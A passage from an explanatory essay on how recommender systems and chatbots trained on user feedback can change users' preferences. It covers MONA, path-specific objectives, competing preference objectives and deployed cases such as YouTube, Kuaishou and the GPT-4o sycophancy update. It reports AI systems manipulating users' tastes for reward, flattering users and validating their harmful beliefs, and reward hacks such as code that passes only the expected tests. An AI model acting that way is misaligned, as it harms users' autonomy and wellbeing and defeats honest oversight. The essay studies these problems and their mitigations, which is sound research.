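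A forecast can have the same effect if it correctly predicts Bob's later ratings. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the reward the best policy would collect afterwards, MONA finds a policy that is also optimal for the ordinary long-horizon objective, and they offer this as proof that MONA need not perform worse. But if a recommender is trained on users' reactions, a perfect forecast of reward also restores the whole incentive to influence them. MONA protects Bob only if the overseer would reject his conversion despite the high ratings that would follow.

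MONA therefore conflicts with the hindsight feedback of Liang and colleagues, who made a shopping chatbot more honest by collecting ratings after the outcome. Hindsight feedback addresses sycophancy, which Farquhar and colleagues regard as a hack that needs only one step. They would rather keep approval based on forecasts and use other methods against sycophancy.

### What MONA gives up and what applies to users

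A MONA agent has no incentive to learn a plan whose value the overseer can't see, even if the plan is excellent. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but later proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had difficulty learning that move. In 2025 they judged the method probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended closer monitoring instead.

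In theory, an agent trained with MONA earns at least as much reward as an expert if training works perfectly and approval equals the reward that the expert's policy would go on to collect. MONA can therefore do better than imitation, although it usually earns less reward than ordinary training.

Shortening the horizon doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. An agent may take the first step of a harmful plan because that step brings immediate reward, as clickbait does. MONA also can't prevent tricks that fit into one step, such as writing code that works only on the expected test cases. The designer must therefore make each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

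None of these tests involved users or measured anyone's preferences. The result about incentives should still apply to a recommender, because it depends on which rewards count, not on whether the later state is a blocked camera or a change in a user's taste. If approval doesn't depend on the user's later reactions, the agent gains nothing by influencing them.

However, if the reward still includes the user's immediate reaction, the agent can gain by influencing that reaction, as it can with ordinary ratings of single replies. The method also doesn't undo earlier influence. The recommendations to a converted Bob will stop only if the overseer's approval for leaving him alone exceeds its approval for continuing them by more than 200 points, the gap between his two ratings. The designer could instead drop Bob's reactions from the reward and use only the overseer's judgement. Farquhar and colleagues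 note that Everitt and colleagues' recommender, which learns from predicted clicks under the user's original preferences, is a special case of MONA with the environment's reward removed.

The overseer also has to decide which changes in the user are good. A teacher can probably judge this for an exercise, but it is harder to say who should judge it for a political news feed.

### Leaving out reward gained through changed preferences

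With path-specific objectives, the designer marks some parts of the situation as delicate and doesn't have to judge each action. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, a part is delicate if it is hard to define a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A user's political opinions are an example, since few people would trust a designer to list the opinions a recommender should produce.

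The causal diagram has four nodes for each step: the action, the reward, the delicate state (here, the user's preferences) and everything else, called the robust state. The action, preferences and robust state at each step affect the preferences and robust state at the next. The reward depends on the preferences and the robust state, so an agent can raise later rewards by changing either one.

The method removes the arrows that run into the preferences from the agent's actions and from the robust state, starting with the present decision. Preferences still affect the reward, but no chain of arrows leads from the action to them. An ordinary agent maximises the expected value of

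$$U(a, Z_a)$$

where U is the total reward, a is the action and Z_a is the course that the user's preferences take after that action. The path-specific objective is

$$U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

where ā is a default action, such as showing a random video, and Z with ā below it is the course that preferences would have taken after the default. The agent still plans over many steps and counts the later rewards, but it counts them as though its action had left the user's preferences on the default course.

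An example in the paper shows how this differs from trying to keep everything unchanged. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point, and the short route earns 10 but has a person standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. The designers mark the person's position as delicate, so the path-specific agent calculates its reward as though the person would stay on the path whatever the agent did. Pushing has no value in that calculation, so it takes the long route. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short route. Similarly, a recommender could adapt to a taste that a user acquired elsewhere, yet have no incentive to create that taste itself.

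The designer must estimate the default course, and the most principled way is to simulate what would happen under a trusted policy. A designer who can't do this might use a rule for how preferences usually develop, or assume they stay fixed. Experiments alone can't provide the estimate for effects over more than one step, because nobody can observe how a person who has watched a video would behave with the tastes of someone who hasn't. The designer therefore needs a simulator or extra assumptions, and must also measure the preferences at least partly.

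### Slower drift and the need for stability

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* includes a test on the simulated news site of Krueger and colleagues. The researchers treated users' interests as delicate but let the recommender win users' loyalty through good service. As in the earlier experiment, selection between recommenders provided the incentive to change users.

The researchers changed only the score used for this selection. They scored each recommender by how well it would have done if users' interests had followed a default course. They tried three default courses: interests stayed fixed, grew according to a simple rule, or changed as they did in a simulation with random recommendations.

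In 100 runs of each method, all three versions slowed the drift in users' interests compared with ordinary selection and were about as accurate. The version that simulated random recommendations did slightly better than the other two. Loyalty changed about as much as under ordinary selection, as the researchers intended. The calculations added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping, which moves recommenders between groups of users, reduced the drift at first but increased it by the end.

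Users' interests still drifted under every version of the method. Even completely random recommendations changed them somewhat, and accurate recommenders changed them faster because they showed each user the same topics more often. The method removes the reward for changing users' interests but doesn't prevent the changes that good recommendations cause.

For this reason, the paper adds a condition called stability. Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. The paper compares a stable state to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a hammer.

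A single example can show that a state is unstable, but stability is hard to prove. The paper suggests that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand many competing influences. But it also says they could be unstable if the content that most interests people with a certain outlook also happens to radicalise them. A path-specific recommender would still show them that content, because people with their default preferences would find it interesting.

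### Whose preferences should count

Choosing a default also means choosing whose preferences to use when scoring the agent's behaviour. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a user asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food, so the assistant must choose between her earlier and later preferences.

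Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such cases. The table applies them to Bob over ten steps, with the same ratings and preference changes as before.

| objective | whose preferences score each step | original Bob | Bob already converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| real-time | his at that step | converts him | keeps showing conspiracies |
| final | his at the end | converts him | keeps showing conspiracies |
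| initial | his at the start | leaves him alone | keeps showing conspiracies |
| natural shifts | those he would have had without the system | leaves him alone | shows one more, then stops |
| constrained real-time | his at that step, but the system may not alter their natural course | leaves him alone | leaves him alone |
| myopic | his at that step, ignoring later steps | leaves him alone | keeps showing conspiracies |
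| privileged | those of a version that the designer picks | depends on the version | depends on the version |
| unanimous | every version must accept the result | leaves him alone | leaves him alone |

Final preferences are a reasonable standard because people often judge better in hindsight. But optimising for them rewards converting Bob even at a horizon of one step, because Bob scores the exposure after it has converted him. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to training language models on ratings that people give after reading a reply.

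Scoring a system by the user's initial preferences protects Bob if he still has his original preferences when the system starts, but it can trap him if he has already been converted. If chance then restored his original preferences, the system would convert him again, because its score would still depend on the converted ones. Updating the preferences used for scoring from time to time may not help, since a converted Bob would say he wanted more of the same. A therapy chatbot with this objective could likewise keep encouraging an unhealthy way of thinking that the user would otherwise have come to question.

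Methods based on natural shifts allow preference changes that would have happened without the system. Carroll and colleagues place path-specific objectives in this group, along with the penalty for unnatural shifts used in the earlier recommender simulation. However, these methods do not help people resist changes for the worse that would have happened without the system.

The writer's curse, an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, illustrates a further problem. Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he does nothing about it. An assistant could motivate him to start, but once he became a poet he would dislike the life and rate each step of it at −10.

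If the assistant evaluates outcomes by Derek's initial preferences, its best policy is to turn him into a poet and keep him one. Using his natural preferences gives the same result, because his ambition would have survived without the assistant. Using privileged preferences does too, if the designer chooses those of the ambitious Derek. In each case the best policy changes his preferences, although the objective gives no credit for changing them. The result would be the same even if the poet were a hundred times more miserable, because the objective ignores the poet's ratings. A path-specific objective with the same default would also fail in this way, because Derek's preferences are unstable, meaning that helping him achieve what he wants changes what he wants.

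Only the constrained and unanimous objectives leave both versions of Bob alone. The constrained objective forbids any departure from the natural course of preferences, and in most of the paper's examples this permits only inaction. The unanimous objective is the cautious rule that Carroll and colleagues propose, described earlier, which they call ParetoUD. It allows a policy π only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t)\right]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\left[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

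for every preference state θ that the user could reach. Among the policies that pass, the system must pick one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another.

An agent with this objective would probably not help Derek pursue his greatest ambition, because the poet he might become would object. Under either cautious objective, the fitness app would not even help Diana maintain an exercise habit she wanted to keep.

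Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits unwanted influence in some cases or is too cautious to be useful in many. Their examples are small and use invented ratings, so they prove that each failure is possible but don't show how common it would be. The examples already assume perfect knowledge of users' preferences, so having that knowledge would not remove the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people usually help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

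They also acknowledge that their model lets people rate what happens to them but not changes in their own preferences. Alice's original request was partly about such a change, because she expected to want fast food later and asked the assistant not to give in. Letting users rate these changes directly might help a system distinguish welcome from unwelcome influence, although Alice could later disagree with her earlier ratings as well.

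## Observation of deployed systems

Companies that run recommenders and chatbots can observe real users instead of simulating them. In an A/B test, they give two versions of a service to randomly chosen groups and compare what the groups do. Several companies have published A/B tests of systems that count rewards further into the future, and mostly report increases in engagement, revenue or return visits, which measure users' behaviour rather than their preferences.

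### Users who learn to ignore ads

A short test of Google's search ads can miss how the ads change users' later behaviour. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that people who have seen irrelevant ads, or clicked through to poor pages, become less likely to click on ads at all, an effect the researchers call ads blindness. Good ads have the opposite effect.

An ordinary A/B test can't easily measure this. If one group sees more ads than the other, the groups click differently partly because they have different ads in front of them today, and partly because of what they learned from earlier ads. The first effect is often much larger, and it shifts with the season and with other changes to the site. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe two ways to separate them:

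- After the test, both groups see the same ads for a while. Any remaining difference in clicks must come from what they saw before.
- During the test, an extra group sees the new ads for one day only, with different members each day. Both this group and the long-exposed group have the same ads in front of them that day, so a difference in their clicks shows what the long exposure has changed.

A typical study exposed users to a change for about three months. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, each group's willingness to click moved to a new level along a roughly exponential curve, and the rate was about the same for all groups.

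A made-up example shows why the length of the test matters. Suppose that extra ads raise daily revenue by 4% immediately, but users' growing blindness to ads eventually takes away 6%, with 63% of that loss arriving in the first 60 days. A two-week test would show a gain of 3.4%. Daily revenue would fall below its old level after 66 days, and the change would have lost money overall after 169 days.

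Since a company can't run a long study for every change, Google's researchers built a model that predicts the long-run effect from short-run measures of ad quality. In 2011 Google changed its ad-ranking formula to account for each ad's long-term effect. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) designed experiments to measure the long-term effect of ads in a news feed, where revenue and engagement often conflict.

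Google's result is a real-world example of the pattern in the clickbait model. Optimising for the longer term helped users because annoyed users clicked less, which Google could measure. The studies tracked browser cookies rather than people and averaged over whole groups, so they could have missed a minority of users who reacted differently.

A company with this objective also gains when users become more willing to click on ads. In these studies, better ads had that effect, but the objective would reward any other method that worked equally well.

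### YouTube's longer measures of success

YouTube first lengthened its recommender's horizon by changing what it measured. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a system that finds candidate videos and then ranks them. According to *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017), the system maximises expected watch time per video shown, because ranking by clicks often promotes deceptive videos that users don't finish.

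The ranking model learns this by giving each clicked video a weight equal to the time the user spent watching it, a technique that *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a review of the same paper, calls weighted logistic regression. If each unclicked video has a weight of 1, the model's estimate for a video is

$$\frac{\text{total watch time}}{\text{number of times users saw the video and did not click}}$$

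which is close to the average watch time per showing when clicks are rare. Suppose that YouTube shows two videos 100 times each. One gets ten clicks and half a minute of viewing per click, and the other gets three clicks and eight minutes per click. A system that ranks by clicks prefers the first, but by watch time the second wins by 24 minutes to 5.

This change extended the measurement from the click to the end of the viewing. It also replaced one signal with another, so a fall in clickbait could come from the longer measurement or from the new signal. A viewer who finished a video and then stayed away for a week would still count as a success.

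YouTube later used reinforcement learning to account for users' subsequent behaviour. The new recommender may copy the choices of older ones, because its training data come from them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, in which the old system showed the worst items most often. A learner that ignored this bias settled on items of middling value. Once the researchers corrected for how often the old system had shown each item, the learner found the best one.

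The survey also describes the live A/B tests that followed, in which each improved version became the baseline for the next. These tests compared methods of correction, so they can't confirm Minmin Chen's statement in the 2019 talk that longer horizons reduced clickbait.

### A test that nearly isolates the horizon

Another YouTube experiment, described in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), came much closer. The researchers replaced the existing ranking model's prediction of immediate engagement with an estimate of long-term engagement. They kept the same network structure and input features, and left the model's other predictions in the ranking formula.

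To train the new estimate, they added the predicted value of the user's next visit to the engagement from the current one. In simplified form, the training target was

$$e_1+\gamma^{(t_2-t_1)/c}\sum_i p_i Q_i$$

where e₁ is the engagement from the current visit, t₁ and t₂ are the times of the two visits, c sets the time scale, p_i is the probability that the user clicks on item i at the next visit, and Q_i is the long-term value predicted for that item. The discount therefore depends on elapsed time, not on the number of recommendations. With gamma at 0.9 and c at one day, a visit a week later would have a weight of 0.48. (These values are only an illustration.)

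The researchers gave the new version to a small share of users for three weeks. These users spent more time engaged per session than the comparison group, and the difference was consistent and statistically significant. The first three positions on the page accounted for about 95% of engagement, and the gain came mainly from items near the top.

The YouTube experiment is the best published evidence covered here that lengthening the horizon changes what a deployed recommender achieves, because most of the system stayed the same. But it compared only immediate engagement with one longer horizon, so it can't show where a threshold lies. Three weeks may also be too short for slow changes in taste. The extra viewing could have come from videos that led users to others they already wanted, or from videos that made them want more of what YouTube could supply.

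The training procedure also supports Carroll and colleagues' argument about retraining, because the YouTube researchers used the same kind of loop and describe it as a form of policy iteration.

### Training for the next visit

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service, went further and made the return visit itself the target. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, trained a recommender to minimise the time until users opened the app again. If T_i is the gap after session i, the recommender minimises

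$$T_1+\gamma T_2+\gamma^2T_3+\dots$$

The discount applies only between sessions, so videos at the start and end of a session count equally. At each request, the recommender sets the weights of eight predictions, such as watch time, likes and comments, then shows the six videos with the highest combined scores.

Before the live test, the researchers tried several methods in a simulator that they had built from the service's logs:

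| method | average days until return | users who return the next day |
|---|---|---|
| search for fixed weights | 2.036 | 58.7% |
| learning from return times, gamma = 0 | 2.001 | 59.6% |
| learning from return times, gamma = 0.9 | 1.961 | 60.1% |
| full method | 1.892 | 61.8% |

The middle two rows differ only in gamma. Raising it added half a percentage point to next-day retention, and the rest of the method added another 1.7 points. The version with gamma at 0 already took account of the next return visit, so it had a longer horizon than a system trained on clicks.

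In the live test, Cai and colleagues used gamma = 0.95, an effective horizon of 20 sessions. For someone who opens the app four times a day, that is five days. They compared their full method with the search for fixed weights, and after about 100 days the differences were:

| measure | change |
|---|---|
| how often users opened the app | +0.450% |
| daily active users | +0.2% |
| next-day retention | +0.053% |
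| retention after seven days | +0.063% |

These gains are small for any one user, but Cai and colleagues regard a 0.01% increase in retention as statistically significant on such a service. The gains grew slowly until day 80 and then sharply, so a test of a few weeks would have missed most of them.

The live comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon, because the new method also used a different learning algorithm, separate policies for more and less active users, and additional rewards for watch time and for reaching unfamiliar states. Cai and colleagues say that a gamma of 0.95 worked better than other values in their system, but they don't give the figures. Choosing gamma by its results carries the same risk as choosing it by cross-validation.

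A shorter gap between visits is an ambiguous goal because a user who wants to spend fewer evenings on the app, and does, counts as a failure of the recommender.

### Recommenders in 2026

Long horizons are still far from universal. According to *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by staff at the Russian technology company VK, companies typically train the first stage of a recommender, which picks candidates from the whole catalogue, on myopic objectives such as predicting the next item. The paper adds that some prominent recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, including OneRec and OxygenREC, learn to agree with an existing ranking model rather than to maximise long-term reward. The use of reinforcement learning is therefore poor evidence that a deployed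 system optimises over a long horizon.

Matveev and colleagues trained a music recommender with a discount factor of 0.9, which gives an effective horizon of ten tracks. Each track earned 1 point for a "like", plus up to 0.1 points depending on how much of it the user heard. Using recorded data, they estimate that this recommender would earn more reward per session than versions trained to predict either the next track or the next "liked" track. They did not test a live system, and the estimate relies partly on a model of how users respond.

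They also used that model to simulate listeners' future reactions before choosing each track. More simulation raised predicted rewards, even though the trained recommender stayed the same. An operator could therefore make a recommender look further ahead without retraining it, and someone who checked only the gamma used in training would not detect the change.

### Chatbots that keep people talking

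Chai Research, which runs a social chatbot platform, found much larger effects than the recommender studies did. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on labels derived automatically from user interactions. The chatbot generated several possible replies, and the system discarded those that the reward model scored low. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, this lengthened the average conversation by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30% for a model with six billion parameters.

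Selecting replies for engagement was enough to change how long people stayed, without the underlying language model having to plan. But the test introduced a new reward as well as any longer horizon, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from looking ahead. Conversation length also doesn't distinguish users who enjoy the company from those who find it hard to leave.

### The GPT-4o update

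OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-known case of a deployed chatbot becoming more sycophantic after training on users' ratings. In its first announcement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a fuller account. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

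OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the positive user results. It finished the release on 25 April, changed the model's instructions two days later, and began to restore the previous version on 28 April.

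The episode is consistent with the experiments of Williams and colleagues, in which models trained on immediate ratings learned to encourage harmful habits. It also shows how a company can repeat the training error when it chooses between models. The ratings rewarded pleasing replies, and the A/B test then favoured a model that users found pleasing.

However, the update changed several things at once, and OpenAI published no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings or compared horizons. A longer test might have caught the problem if users had tired of the flattery, but the A/B tests already measured usage patterns as well as ratings, and research on the mental-health chatbot Ash suggests that agreement can be associated with higher retention. OpenAI's later decision to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block its release doesn't depend on whether a longer test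 would have caught this one.

### Ratings in the moment and later regret

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, compares users' ratings with signs of harm. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. They call this disempowerment potential because a transcript usually can't show what a person values or what happened afterwards.

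A language model classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of them, about one in 1,300. The most common form was sycophantic agreement, for example with a user who believed that family members or government agencies were conspiring against him. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of any kind, the highest rate of any topic.

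The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025:

| what the conversation contained | share of thumbs up, compared with all rated conversations |
|---|---|
| moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms | higher |
| signs that the user had adopted a false belief | higher |
| signs that the user had acted or judged against their own values | much lower |

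The last two rows support the earlier distinction between harms that users discover and harms that they don't. Some users sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had written, and then said they regretted it. Users who had come to believe in a conspiracy mostly kept believing it. A later rating could therefore penalise the advice in the first case, but probably not in the second.

The low ratings in the last row are partly a result of the method, because the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify these cases. A user who regretted a message the next day but never told Claude would not appear in that row. The comparison also can't show that the harmful replies caused the higher ratings, since nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

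High ratings don't necessarily become strong incentives in training. Sharma and colleagues took 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies and had a model write 32 answers to each. A standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, then picked the best answers. Selecting more strongly by its scores did not reduce the share of disempowering answers or substantially raise it. The preference model was therefore less favourable to such answers than the raw ratings suggested, but it gave little protection against them. The researchers warn that the model that judged the answers was inconsistent.

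They also found that disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations during 2025, especially from about June. They can't say why, but the mix of users may have changed, or people may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

Randomised trials can measure effects on users as well as record their conversations. Sharma and colleagues cite a trial by Cheng and colleagues (2025), which found that talking to a sycophantic model made people less willing to repair a conflict with someone else. Sharma and colleagues also cite two 2025 trials of sustained use, by Luettgau and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to users' well-being. These trials measure later effects much better than ratings do, but they don't compare models trained with different horizons.

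### Why a user comes back

A user may return to a service every day because it gives them what they have always wanted, because they have formed a habit even though they would rather use it less, or because the service has changed their preferences so that they now want what it offers. All three cases count equally towards retention, and a recommender trained on return visits earns the same reward in each.

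Some combinations of data could help to tell them apart:

| evidence | well served | habituated | changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| what they say they want, before and after months of use | stays the same and matches what they watch | stays the same but doesn't match what they watch | moves towards what they watch |
| response to the offer of a daily time limit | usually declines | often accepts | usually declines |
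| choices from a neutral feed afterwards, compared with similar people who never used the recommender | much the same | different at first, then increasingly similar | still different |

Real users will often fit more than one column. A lasting difference may also mean that someone has discovered music they would always have liked, which is hard to distinguish from developing a new taste. A user whose preferences have changed may also be better off, like the pupil who completes the dull exercise.

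Google's method of giving both groups the same ads at the end of a test could be adapted to study the effect of the horizon. A company would train two recommenders on the same signal with different values of gamma and assign users to them at random for several months. It would then give everyone the same feed and see whether the two groups still chose differently. A third group, with a neutral feed throughout, would show how tastes change for other reasons.

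Such long experiments are feasible. In *The consumer welfare effects of online ads*, Collis studied a group of Facebook users from whom the company had withheld ads as part of its normal testing, in an experiment that ran for nine years. Companies keep these groups to measure the combined effect of many changes over time, but this one tested ads, not the ranking of posts. To study preferences, the company would also have to survey users before the test began, because users might not accurately remember their earlier tastes if these had changed.
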